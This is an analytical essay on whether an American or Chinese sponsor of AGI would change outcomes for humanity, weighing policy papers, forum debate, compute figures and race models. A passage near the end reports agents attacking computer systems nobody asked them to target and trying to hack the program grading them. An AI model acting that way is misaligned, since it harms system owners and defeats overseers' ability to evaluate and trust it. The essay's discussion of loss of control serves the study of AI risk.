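# Would It Matter Which Country Builds AGI? The United States, China and the Outcome for Humanity

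## What the question asks, and how the United States and China build AI now

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as skilled humans. The companies closest to building it are American and Chinese, and many politicians and executives in the United States assume the world would be better off if an American project built it first. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how technology firms spread that idea through newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings. The idea may be true or false regardless of who promoted it, and all the evidence is indirect because no country has had AGI yet.

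Tomás B. (2025) states the problem most plainly in *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, a short post of 19 April on the discussion forum LessWrong. (CCP stands for the Chinese Communist Party, which rules China as a one-party state, and USG for the US government.) Tomás B., a citizen of neither country, doubted that a contest between great powers was a sensible way to think about AGI, but accepted for the sake of argument that AGI will serve the national interest of whichever power builds it. Tomás B. then asked why an outsider should expect American AGI to be better, and whether anyone had written out a justification, naming Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner as people who seemed to treat the answer as an axiom. Tomás B. raised one point in China's favour, which was that the CCP looked well ahead if the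 intelligence of the governing class matters. The post drew 87 comments, and a June 2026 essay, *China won't win the AI race*, returned to the question.

It is unclear what "aligned with a great power" means. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what particular people, its developers or users, intend, but a state is made up of many people who disagree. Tomás B. asked what it would even mean to align an AGI with "Democracy", or with the American Constitution. A safer term is "national sponsor", meaning the state under whose law, funding or command an AGI project runs, whether or not the state owns it. An AGI with an American sponsor need not have values that most Americans would recognise.

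### Three stages at which the sponsor could matter

In a reply to Tomás B.'s post, Jackson Wagner complained that people go straight to asking which country's leaders are more righteous. Wagner argued that they should first ask whether that country's labs are likely to produce an aligned superintelligence (AI far more capable than the best humans in every field), and only then what its leaders would do with it. If the labs fail, the result may be loss of control, in which no human group can correct or stop the AI.

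How much it matters which country builds AGI depends partly on how likely humans are to keep control of it. For a given country, let p be the probability that they do, G the value of the outcome if they do, and L the value if they do not. The expected value of AGI built by that country is pG + (1 − p)L. An AI that nobody can correct is presumably about as bad whichever country builds it, so L is roughly the same for both. If p is also the same, the difference in expected value between the countries is about p times the difference in G, which reflects their politics. A p of 0.9 would preserve 90% of that political difference, and a p of 0.1 only 10%. If p differs between the countries, the one with worse politics but more careful engineers could have the higher expected value.

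If humans do keep control, it also matters which humans have it. The commenter sanyer, also replying to Tomás B., thought it impossible to align AGI with democracy. Sanyer argued that whichever group controlled a superintelligence would gain a decisive strategic advantage (a superiority so great that its holder could impose its will on all rivals) over everyone else in its own country, and that the checks that make a country democratic would then fail. Another commenter, Mateusz Bagiński, countered that an AI might find a better way of combining people's preferences than present-day elections, and so leave citizens with more influence than before. Sanyer conceded that this could happen but thought it far more likely that the builders would align the system to themselves. If courts, voters or party bodies could not restrain such a group, calling it "American" or "Chinese" would describe little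 more than where it lives.

The last stage is what the people in control do with the AI, which can affect citizens and foreigners very differently. Afterimage, a non-American in the discussion, agreed that Americans would be better off if America won and gave the United States a slight edge overall, but had trouble seeing a good outcome for people who are neither American nor Chinese under the present leaders of either country. Nearly four in five people are neither American nor Chinese. Evidence about how a government treats its own citizens therefore answers only part of Tomás B.'s question, and it is the smaller part for most of humanity.

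### Forms of sponsorship

A state can sponsor AGI by letting private companies build it under its laws, with their own money and for their own customers. It can go further and become a large customer or patron, trading contracts, funds or computing power for some say over the work. Or it can run a single project itself, as the United States did with the atomic bomb. Each form involves different people in decisions about whether to train, release or use a system, and people who accept that the sponsor matters still dispute whether one project is better than several. The form can also change late in development. Afterimage expected both governments to take over as AI neared superintelligence, arguing that no state would have left the first nuclear bomb in the hands of the company that invented it.

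In late 2026 both countries rely on competing companies. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from the commission that advises the US Congress on China, counts several organisations near the frontier of AI capability on each side. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three leading American labs with a changing group of dozens in China.

American labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind raise private capital and sell to both the public and the federal government. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each.

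The closest thing the United States has to a central AI project is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025 and the Energy Department leads. It is a programme for applying AI to research, with no plan to train a larger general model, though American officials compare its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project. The Chinese business site Huxiu repeated that comparison in its headline. *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026), published when the department announced the first 278 projects in July, reports that federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion to the mission. According to Huxiu's *美国正式启动创世纪计划* (2026), universities lead 168 of the projects, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and non-profit organisations four. The work covers fields such as nuclear energy, new materials and quantum computing, and the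 goal is to double the productivity of American science and engineering within ten years.

The White House web page *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* carries the slogan "We intend to win it" above a list of initiatives. The list starts with the Genesis Mission, followed by faster permits for data centres, exports of American chips and models, and AI lessons for schools. Despite the page's title, none of these is a government project to build AGI.

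China's labs are mostly companies too, though the state is more involved than in the United States. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, Moonshot is a start-up and Alibaba is a listed retail and cloud-computing group. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from a company that competes with these labs, describes them as under the jurisdiction and control of the CCP, puts Beijing's spending on AI and semiconductors in the tens of billions of dollars, and reports that the Chinese military already buys DeepSeek models. China's published national plans, however, are mainly about using AI. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* describes the 2017 New Generation AI Development Plan and the more recent AI+ (or "AI Plus") Initiative as efforts to bring AI into manufacturing, health care, scientific research, education and government services. USCC contrasts the leading American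 labs, which have bet on ever larger frontier models, with China, which has organised around openly published models and rapid deployment.

Neither AI+ nor the 2017 plan is a central AGI project. Published plans are weak evidence about secret ones in either China or the United States, and US intelligence agencies say China has a national strategy to become the world's most influential AI power by 2030. But a country could pursue that aim through cheap, widespread models without being the first to reach AGI.

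### The American lead in models and compute

The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a single index of AI capability. On that index, every model at the frontier from 2023 to the end of 2025 came from the United States. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, and the gap ranged from four to 14 months.

Figures from 2026 are mostly lower. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts the gap at two to three months, down from 12–14 months. Anthropic's estimate in May was "at least several months". Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted how many days open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, took to match closed models' earlier scores. On 3 December, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177. In a similar comparison, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months for the first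 part of 2026. Some Chinese labs now keep their best models closed, so the national gap may be a little smaller than these open-weight comparisons suggest.

Stanford University's AI Index put the performance gap between American and Chinese models at 2.7 per cent, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state-owned China Daily, put it at around 3 per cent in October. "Near parity" is a generous reading of these numbers, because a few points near the top of a test can represent months of work.

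The gap also varies with the task. In July the American and British governments' AI testing institutes tested how well Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, could mount cyberattacks. One test, described in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), gives a model a known software flaw and measures whether it can build a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2, according to Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. The gap soon narrowed. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) finds that, on three new simulated networks, the October model performs about as well as one that Anthropic released in June. The British institute had estimated in July that open-weight models trailed by four to seven months on such tasks,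 down from six to ten through most of 2025.

The American lead is far larger in compute, the computing power that trains and runs AI. A Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025, cited by the law and security journal Just Security, estimated that the United States had about 74 per cent of the world's high-end AI compute and China had 14 per cent. David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, estimates that the best chips from the American firm Nvidia are five to eight times as powerful as the best from China's Huawei, and expects they might be 17 times as powerful by 2027. The gap in total output is even larger. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei will produce 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027.

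Chinese developers are not limited to chips made in China, however. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from CNAS, another Washington think tank, describes how they smuggle chips and rent foreign hardware remotely to get round American export controls. CNAS still judges China's deficit to be large and growing.

The United States has a fivefold advantage in compute but a lead of only a few months, which Anthropic attributes to Chinese talent, gaps in the export controls, and distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this explanation, since the remedy it proposes is tighter restrictions on its Chinese competitors. But the explanation matters for judging how firm the lead is. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) divides Chinese capability into a homegrown part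 (domestic chips, talent and data) and a part derived from the United States (distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and the use of American models as tools), and examines what would happen to the gap if American companies slowed down. If Chinese progress were wholly homegrown, a three-month lead would last about three months once American progress stopped. The more Chinese progress derives from American models, the more an American slowdown would slow China too.

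### The choice that decision-makers face

These numbers bear on an objection that Erich Grunewald raised in another reply to Tomás B.'s post. Grunewald preferred an American AGI because of the country's openness and legal checks, but pointed out that hardly anyone faces a choice between AGI in the United States and AGI in China. Grunewald considered it more accurate, though still flawed, to compare AGI in the United States alone with AGI in both countries. A better comparison, in Grunewald's view, is between a Chinese AGI that arrives 6 to 12 months after the American one and a Chinese AGI that arrives 3 to 6 months after it.

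Tighter export controls on chips may lengthen the time before China has AGI, and looser ones may shorten it, but neither is likely to permanently limit the technology to one country. For an official weighing such controls, the benefit of an American lead is therefore the good the extra months would do, minus the drawbacks of gaining them. That benefit could be much smaller than the difference between a world under American AGI and a world under Chinese AGI, even for someone who thinks that difference is enormous.

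Suppose the United States reaches AGI a year or two before China. The essayist Gwern asks advocates of racing, "Then what?" Other countries would know it could be done, and would copy, steal or rebuild it. A former member of OpenAI's AGI Readiness team also argues in *Contain and verify* that being first is not enough, because the rival still gets its own system. Asia Society notes that the American nuclear monopoly lasted four years.

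Anthropic thinks a lead of months matters a great deal. It argues that the United States and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, which would let democracies set the rules for AI and negotiate with Beijing from strength. Its argument assumes that AI will help build its successors. More compute would allow more experiments, better models would run them, and an early advantage would grow instead of fading. If so, even a short lead might become a decisive strategic advantage, and Grunewald's small difference in timing would again become Tomás B.'s choice between two masters. Without that feedback, and with a lead near the three months that Raschka measured, the world would get both AGIs in quick succession. Anthropic also describes a future in which Chinese labs overtake American ones, so the order of arrival is uncertain too.

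## The case that a democratic sponsor would be better

*The free world must prevail*, a chapter of Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024), had already offered the kind of justification that Tomás B. asked for. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has since developed the part of the case about repression.

Aschenbrenner's argument started with military power. In the 1991 Gulf War, a US-led coalition had weapons 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's. It destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war, and lost 292 people while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000. Aschenbrenner predicted that superintelligence would produce a century's worth of military inventions in less than ten years, so a lead of one to three years could give as large an advantage as the coalition had. Whoever had that lead could impose terms on everyone else, and might be able to destroy a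 rival's nuclear weapons before the rival could fire them.

It would then matter a great deal who held this power. A dictator could staff the army and police with machines that always obey, and use other AI systems to check every citizen for dissent. No past dictatorship has been permanent, but obedient machines would remove the danger of coups and revolts, and superiority over other countries would remove the danger of defeat. This would lead to lock-in, where a set of rulers, rules or values becomes practically impossible to change.

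Aschenbrenner professed not to know what the right values are, and defended democracy as a way of finding and correcting mistakes through experiment and competition. This part of the argument does not depend on American values being better, so it should carry the most weight with someone in Lagos or Jakarta, who has no particular reason to prefer them to Chinese ones. If the CCP locked in its power, nobody could correct its mistakes. The same objection applies to an American government that nobody could vote out, and Aschenbrenner offered only the hope that whoever held superintelligence would resist the temptation to crush opposition.

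A lead would also give the United States time to work on safety. Aschenbrenner argued that a two-year lead would let it pause for six months at the most dangerous stage to make sure it could control its systems, while a two-month lead would leave no margin. A safety treaty with China seemed "fanciful" to him unless the United States had clearly won first. By his reasoning, the current lead of about three months makes the United States very little safer.

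### Rule without human enforcers

The most important argument in the case is about the people who carry out repression. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay of January 2026, and Anthropic, in its *2028* paper, both make a version of it. It has four steps:

1. Repression takes many hands. A government needs people to watch, arrest, guard and, if it comes to that, shoot.
2. Those people can refuse, and the risk that they will limits what a ruler dares to order.
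3. Sufficiently capable AI could do the watching and armed drones the shooting, so the ruler would no longer need them.
4. A democracy that lost this limit would still have courts, elections and a free press. In a one-party state that already represses its people, the enforcers' reluctance is close to the only internal limit there is, and nothing would replace it.

Amodei gives examples of how closely such a government might watch and influence its citizens. Millions or billions of drones could follow every citizen. An AI that read all electronic messages could list everyone who disagreed with the government, including people who had never said so. Other systems could use what they learned about people over years of interaction to persuade them to be loyal.

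Replacing even some of a ruler's enforcers with machines would make refusal less likely to stop a crackdown. Suppose a crackdown works only if 50 units all obey, and each has a 5% chance of refusing. If they decide independently, all 50 will obey about 8% of the time. If machines take over most of the work and the ruler needs only five units, the figure rises to 77%. Real refusals are not independent, because one mutiny encourages others and an execution discourages them, but the fewer people a ruler depends on, the fewer can refuse. Amodei's main fear about autonomous weapons is that a handful of people could command an army of drones without anyone else's cooperation.

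None of this is particular to China. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei applies the same reasoning to the United States, arguing that trained soldiers are more likely than a drone army to object to an unlawful order. He wants to ban the use of fully autonomous weapons against Americans. His January essay ranks the actors he most worries would use AI to seize power, with the CCP first and democracies with competitive AI second. He concedes that AI might let democratic governments get round the usual safeguards, and that some of those safeguards are already eroding.

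The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* reports that Anthropic supplies its model Claude to classified American networks through partners that include the data firm Palantir, and that US immigration officers use Palantir to track down migrants. The argument about enforcers therefore favours an American sponsor only to the extent that American courts, legislators and voters could still stop a president who no longer needed soldiers' consent.

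### The evidence from Xinjiang

Aschenbrenner, Amodei and Anthropic all cite the CCP's treatment of the Uyghurs, a largely Muslim minority in the north-western region of Xinjiang, as evidence that it would use AI in this way. According to Anthropic, state security agencies there have systematically used facial recognition, biometric data and communications monitoring to repress people on a scale that humans alone could not. Situational Awareness puts the number of Uyghurs sent to camps at a million. It also lists surveillance methods used in China more generally, including phone tracking, DNA databases and recruiting citizens to report on their neighbours. The UN human rights office concluded in 2022 that the detentions might amount to crimes against humanity. China's government rejects that finding and has described the camps as vocational training centres.

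Xinjiang is good evidence that the CCP will use whatever surveillance technology it has against people it distrusts. It is weaker evidence that AI removes a limit that human enforcers had imposed. Detaining a million people took many police and guards, and any refusals among them were too few to stop it. This suggests that enforcers' reluctance gave the Uyghurs little protection even before AI was very capable.

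Enforcers' reluctance to use violence may matter more elsewhere in China. Most soldiers and police belong to the Han majority, and people are probably slower to use violence against those they identify with. Anthropic expects more capable AI to make the methods used in Xinjiang cheaper. AI might also let the party apply those methods to the Han majority, whom its enforcers would otherwise hesitate to treat so harshly. This extrapolation from Xinjiang is plausible, but it goes well beyond what has happened there.

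### What an American lead would do for people in China

These arguments explain why powerful AI in the CCP's hands would be bad for people in China, but they don't show that those people would be better off if the United States built it first. A government needs capable AI to control its own population, but not the best in the world, and a government that was a year behind would still have AI that was good enough. Amodei recognizes that even if several powers balanced one another, each could repress its own people, who would have no powerful AI to defend themselves with, and the world might be divided into autocratic blocs as in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*.

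So a great deal depends on what American leaders would do with their lead, and the advocates disagree about this. Situational Awareness proposes offering China a deal once it knows it cannot win. China would accept safety rules and limits on dangerous weapons, and in return the United States would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and stay out of China's internal affairs. The deal would leave people in China under CCP rule.

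Amodei wants democracies to use their superiority to contain autocracies and limit their abuses. He would also give AI to intelligence services to weaken autocracies from the inside. *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China* (Corr, 2025) summarises an earlier, gentler version of the plan, in which democracies would offer autocracies the benefits of AI in return for non-aggression. They would also use AI to get information past the censors, until Chinese citizens achieved democratic reforms themselves.

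Either of Amodei's versions would do more for people in China than Aschenbrenner's deal, if it worked. Both would also give the CCP a stronger reason to fear an American lead and try to prevent it.

### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

In May 2026, Anthropic presented these arguments as a choice between two scenarios for American policymakers. In the first, policymakers have closed the gaps in export controls on chips and disrupted distillation by Chinese labs. The American lead of one to two years is still growing in 2028, so Chinese labs will not match that year's breakthroughs until 2029 or 2030. Chinese AI firms compete for customers abroad only in a few autocracies. Other countries want to join the leading coalition, which strengthens it further.

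In the second scenario, policymakers have left the gaps open. Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China makes up for the lag by adopting them faster, in its army as well as its economy. Its military hackers gain access to critical infrastructure in most countries. Huawei and Alibaba run data centres around the world, especially in poorer countries, which gives the CCP influence over the economies that rely on them.

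The gap in this future is about as large as today's. Anthropic fears a gap of that size at a time when each new model can do much more.

Anthropic's best example is its own Mythos Preview, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave it only to selected partners in April 2026, and with its help the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. If a Chinese lab had built such a model first, Anthropic argues, the CCP would have had first access and could have used it against American infrastructure. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, grants in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* that the argument has some merit. Chinese rules on reporting software flaws might oblige a lab to tell the government first, although Ding finds it unclear whom the rules cover and how serious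 a flaw must be. The example shows that even a lead of months can decide who is able to fix flaws or exploit them first, but it falls far short of showing that such a lead would decide who rules the world.

Anthropic stands to gain from its first scenario, in which its Chinese competitors lose most of their foreign customers. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the company is preparing to sell shares to the public and boasts of a potential market worth $30 trillion.

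Anthropic has also given up some business. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, testimony to a Senate subcommittee, the company's head of national security describes a ban on selling to majority Chinese-owned firms anywhere in the world (Chhabra, 2025). But the ban also keeps Anthropic's models from competitors, so it is weak evidence of the company's motives. Interested parties can be right, but their interest is a reason to look hardest at the claims for which they give the least evidence.

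Ding thinks many of the paper's claims are of that sort. His most serious charge is that Anthropic offers a false choice between the world supporting American leadership and authoritarian AI taking over. He has written about AI surveillance for years and considers it a real concern, but says it is "a big leap" from China keeping pace in AI to entrenched repression around the world.

Ding also does not accept that countries will have to choose between an all-American and an all-Chinese system. The American start-up Perplexity lets its subscribers use a model from Moonshot, and previously offered a version of DeepSeek's R1 with extra training to remove the censorship. Ding expects AI to spread through economies and armies over decades, which would make 2028 much less decisive.

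In Anthropic's defence, it presents the scenarios as illustrations of how present policy could affect the world of 2028, and officials do have to decide whether to tighten chip export rules. But this doesn't answer the stronger part of Ding's complaint. The two scenarios vary the length of the American lead but keep the character of each government fixed. Neither includes the United States abusing a two-year lead, or the two countries agreeing on limits while the gap is small. Amodei has discussed abuse by democracies at length elsewhere, so the case as a whole can account for it, but someone who read only this paper would conclude that a longer American lead is always better.

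Anthropic claims that exported Chinese surveillance technology has already helped autocrats in other countries stifle dissent, and that a Chinese lead could strengthen repression around the world. Ding also suspects that this argument repeats the mistake many Americans once made in expecting the internet to bring democracy wherever it went. Ding quotes the internet scholars Christopher Yoo and Alex Mueller, who see no reason why Chinese-style networks should increase repression by governments "that have not already embraced authoritarianism".

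That qualification is compatible with most of Anthropic's claim. A surveillance system might do no harm in Denmark and still help an existing dictatorship find its critics sooner, and many people live under dictatorships. Yoo and Mueller were also writing about internet infrastructure, which is less useful to a secret police force than an AI that can read everyone's messages. But Ding argues from an analogy and Anthropic only asserts the effect, and neither measures how much repression the exports have caused. For people in countries that are already democratic, the export argument gives little reason to prefer an American sponsor.

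### Repression at home and danger abroad

Foreigners have a more basic reason to doubt the case. *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, Current Affairs' reply to Amodei's January essay, argues that authoritarianism describes how a state treats its own people and does not make it a threat to anyone else. The article argues for comparing how aggressive the two countries are instead, and considers the United States far worse, citing its wars since Vietnam and its seizure of Venezuela's president.

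Past conduct may be a poor guide, however, if AI gives one country a decisive strategic advantage. Whatever restraint China has shown came when the United States could have resisted it. Situational Awareness allows that a CCP with superintelligence might leave other countries alone, but says the history of dictators offers little reassurance and cites the party's aim of taking Taiwan by force. But the concern applies to both countries. A decisive advantage would also free the United States from the rivals that now constrain it, and the United States has the more interventionist record.

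Lock-in is a better reply. An American president who bullies other countries eventually leaves office, and the next one may behave differently. If AI made the CCP's leaders impossible to remove, other countries would have to live with whatever foreign policy those leaders chose. Foreigners can't vote in American elections, so they benefit only from the corrections that American voters want. But the chance of such corrections still gives people outside both countries a reason to care how China is governed, even if they don't expect an invasion.

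Current Affairs also fears that the case for an American lead could cause the conflict it is meant to prevent, because each side's defensive preparations look like aggression to the other. Beijing's response to Amodei's more recent essays partly supports this. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) argued that AI companies must slow down. He proposed that companies admit outside evaluators, and that democracies agree limits on the pace of progress and try to coordinate with authoritarian governments too. He also asked Washington to stop selling powerful chips to China. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that China's commerce ministry took the essay as further proof that the United States wanted "technological hegemony". Stan also reports that the Chinese technology commentator Xiang Ligang complained that Amodei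 sought China's cooperation while trying to slow it down.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) repeats that authoritarian states must not build AI first, and favours working with China on safety while keeping the export controls. Anthropic believes that Beijing will negotiate more productively when it is well behind, but Ding expects tighter chip controls to undermine cooperation. There is little evidence either way yet. The existing controls have not ruled out all cooperation, since the White House took steps in September to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

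### Moral progress under one-party rule

In October 2025, Oscar Delaney, who is not American, made a different case for an American lead. Delaney judged possible futures mainly by how well the beings in them would fare, including the trillions of people or digital minds that might exist if civilisation spread into space. By that standard, Delaney argued, some common reasons for disliking the CCP matter less than they seem to. Rulers who knew that nobody could overthrow them might care less about what people said. Superintelligence might let planners run an economy without disasters like the Great Leap Forward, the Chinese campaign that led to mass famine around 1960. Even the persecution of minorities, which Delaney called deeply tragic, would be a very small part of such a large future. Average welfare under the CCP might therefore be fairly high, but Delaney was far from confident of this,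 because authoritarian regimes have rarely relaxed their control even when secure.

Delaney objected that such a future would miss most of what was possible. Over recent centuries people have come to take seriously the interests of peasants, women, ethnic minorities and animals, and the best futures may need further changes of that kind, perhaps extending to digital minds. New moral ideas need a society where people can propose them and persuade others. That process might stop if power were in the hands of one or a few party leaders.

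Delaney believed that most moral progress had begun in the West, but did not attribute this to culture. Taiwan shares China's cultural heritage and has done much better on liberalism and pluralism since developing democratic institutions. One case cannot prove that the institutions made the difference, but it suggests that Chinese culture does not rule out a liberal society. The argument for a democratic sponsor is therefore about the CCP's system of government, not Chinese people.

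The size of the loss depends on how much better the best futures are than merely good ones. Suppose CCP rule would reliably produce a future worth 1, and the best possible future is worth 1,000. A free society with a 1% chance of reaching the best future and a 99% chance of a future worth 0 would still have ten times the expected value. Someone who doubts that good futures differ so much in value, or who gives little weight to beings that do not exist yet, has much less reason to accept the argument.

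The cryptographer Wei Dai replied that a free society also allows terrible ideas. Dai argued that the belief that some people deserve eternal punishment is far more prominent in the West, and that groups with vast computing power might break away after AGI and live by their own rules. In the example, this would mean that some futures are worth much less than nothing. If those are as likely as the best ones, the wider range of outcomes in a free society is no advantage.

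Another participant had helped to run a survey that points the other way on punishment. The researchers excluded inattentive respondents, which left 1,084 of 2,980. Among those remaining, 16 to 19 per cent in China consistently endorsed making people who deserve it suffer forever, compared with 10 to 14 per cent in the United States. Online answers to such strange questions are weak evidence, but they do not support the idea that a Chinese-led future would be safer in this respect.

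Dai also doubted that pluralism would survive AGI anywhere, because the most efficient economy might be one in which copies of a single AI, or systems that share its values, make all the decisions. People with other values would then have little influence, whichever country built AGI. Delaney's argument depends on American pluralism surviving superintelligence. Dai considered both futures extremely risky and was torn between them, but thought the Chinese one might be slightly preferable, despite a family history with the CCP.

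## The case that the sponsor would matter little

The case for a democratic sponsor assumes that whoever builds AGI will stay in control of it. Many AI researchers doubt this. If they are right, an American AGI and a Chinese AGI could lead to the same disaster. Other researchers think humans could keep control, but argue that a race would push both countries into building AI with too little care.

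### An AI that serves no country

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, take the most extreme position. They mean the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, literally, and "anyone" includes a democracy with good intentions. In their view, developers cannot choose the goals of the systems they train, and a superintelligence with almost any goal other than human welfare would destroy humanity in pursuing it.

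In *The Hopium Wars*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2024) made a similar argument against the earlier version of Amodei's plan, in which a coalition of democracies, the "entente", would race ahead in AI. Tegmark called this a suicide race. Both sides lose such a race as soon as either crosses the finish line, whereas the winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser.

Tegmark's argument rests on the premise that AGI will probably arrive before anyone knows how to control it. He argued that most alignment work trains language models not to say bad things, which is different from giving them good goals. He also expected the first AGI to combine language models with memory, databases and other tools, and research on controlling such hybrids had barely begun. He challenged anyone who disagreed to publish a plan for controlling AGI. He thought companies that claimed to have a secret plan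 were lying, because a company with a real one would share it so that AGI would be under control even if a rival built it first.

These points show that nobody had a reliable method of control in 2024, but they do not show that nobody will have one in time. Tegmark based that further claim mainly on his own judgement, after seven years of safety research at MIT.

Amodei shares some of this worry. In September 2026 he described an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack into the program grading them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet. But in November he rejected the idea that building AI carries a fixed chance of disaster, because he believes the risk depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether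 they hold it back when something looks wrong.

Amodei claims that projects associated with the CCP will run risks that American companies "are carefully preventing". If he is right, the sponsor could matter because developers in one country might be more careful than those in the other. Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic a few days before that claim appeared. *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026) reports that Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. These statements by a chief executive and a former employee are poor substitutes for measuring how safely each country's developers work.

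### Weighing control against politics

If a loss of control counts as 0, the expected value of AGI built by a given country is p × V, where p is the chance that humans keep control and V is the value of the outcome if they do. For illustration, suppose V is 1 for an American-led outcome and 0.6 for a Chinese-led one.

| Chance of keeping control | American-led value | Chinese-led value | American advantage |
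|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 in both countries | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| 0.9 in both countries | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 in a racing US, 0.9 in a careful China | 0.50 | 0.54 | −0.04 |

When p, the chance of keeping control, is 0.1, replacing a Chinese project with an American one raises the expected value by 0.04. Doubling the American project's chance of keeping control raises it by 0.10, so anyone as pessimistic as Tegmark should put safety first. When p is 0.9, better safety can add at most 0.10, and the sponsor matters far more.

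In the last row, racing has cut the American p from 0.9 to 0.5, so a careful Chinese project has the higher expected value even though its politics are worse. With these values of V, an American project is better only if its p is more than 0.6 times China's. For someone who values a future under the CCP at 0.1, the careful Chinese project scores only 0.09, so an American project with a p of 0.5 is still much better.

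A commenter on Tegmark's essay wrote that the main disagreement is whether loss of control is a greater danger than permanent authoritarianism. The commenter put Amodei's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5–25%, and guessed that Amodei thought permanent authoritarianism 50–75% likely if nobody acted to prevent it. Someone with those beliefs would think the sponsor very important. Tegmark could agree with everything Amodei has written about the CCP and still think the sponsor unimportant, because he thinks it much less likely that whoever builds AGI would keep control of it.

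In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks why anyone should expect the United States to control AI if it becomes powerful enough to outweigh factories, energy and alliances. Bauschard also makes a weaker argument, that Amodei is inconsistent because he warns in his September essay that AI could escape human control but assumes that Beijing's AI would obediently serve Beijing. This is a little unfair, because Amodei wrote that Chinese projects would run the alignment risks and that "even if they avoid those risks" they could dominate democracies militarily.

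The situation in the final row of the table is unlikely to last, because a Chinese developer that saw its American rivals cutting corners would have a reason to do the same.

### How a race lowers safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a paper from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, models this pressure as a race between several teams to build the first AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

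A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds. The number e is the "enmity" between the teams. If e is 0, a team does not care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose every team knows every other team's capability, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake it only by letting its own safety fall below s − Δ. The runner-up then compares two payoffs:

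- If it overtakes, its AI succeeds with a probability of just under s − Δ, so that is its expected payoff.
- If it holds back, the leader's AI succeeds with probability s, and the runner-up's expected payoff is s(1 − e).

Overtaking is worthwhile when s − Δ > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e. The leader can therefore raise its safety to Δ/e without tempting the runner-up to overtake. Since safety cannot exceed 1, the leader's level is min(1, Δ/e), as Armstrong and colleagues also find.

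Both teams build less safely the more strongly they believe that it matters who wins. With a lead of 0.2, the leader's safety is 1 when enmity is 0.2, 0.4 when enmity is 0.5, and 0.2 when enmity is 1. The chance of disaster rises from zero to 60% and then to 80%, although the technology and the teams' skill stay the same.

In this model, an American who values a Chinese-led success at 0.6, as in the earlier table, has an enmity of 0.4. If the Chinese feel the same way about an American success, a lead of 0.2 allows the leader a safety level of 0.5. An American victory is then worth 0.5 to the American, less than the 0.6 that a perfectly safe Chinese project would be worth. Each side races to prevent the other's success and so runs a high risk of disaster, which both consider worse.

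Nationality does not appear in the formula, so an American leader and a Chinese leader with the same lead and the same enmity would take the same risk. The sponsor could still matter, because the two governments might do very different things with an AI that worked.

Armstrong and colleagues give all the teams the same enmity, e, but their derivation also shows that the leader's safety depends on how much the runner-up would hate to lose, so long as the leader prefers winning to conceding. While the United States is ahead, then, Beijing's fear of an American victory matters more than Washington's fear of a Chinese one.

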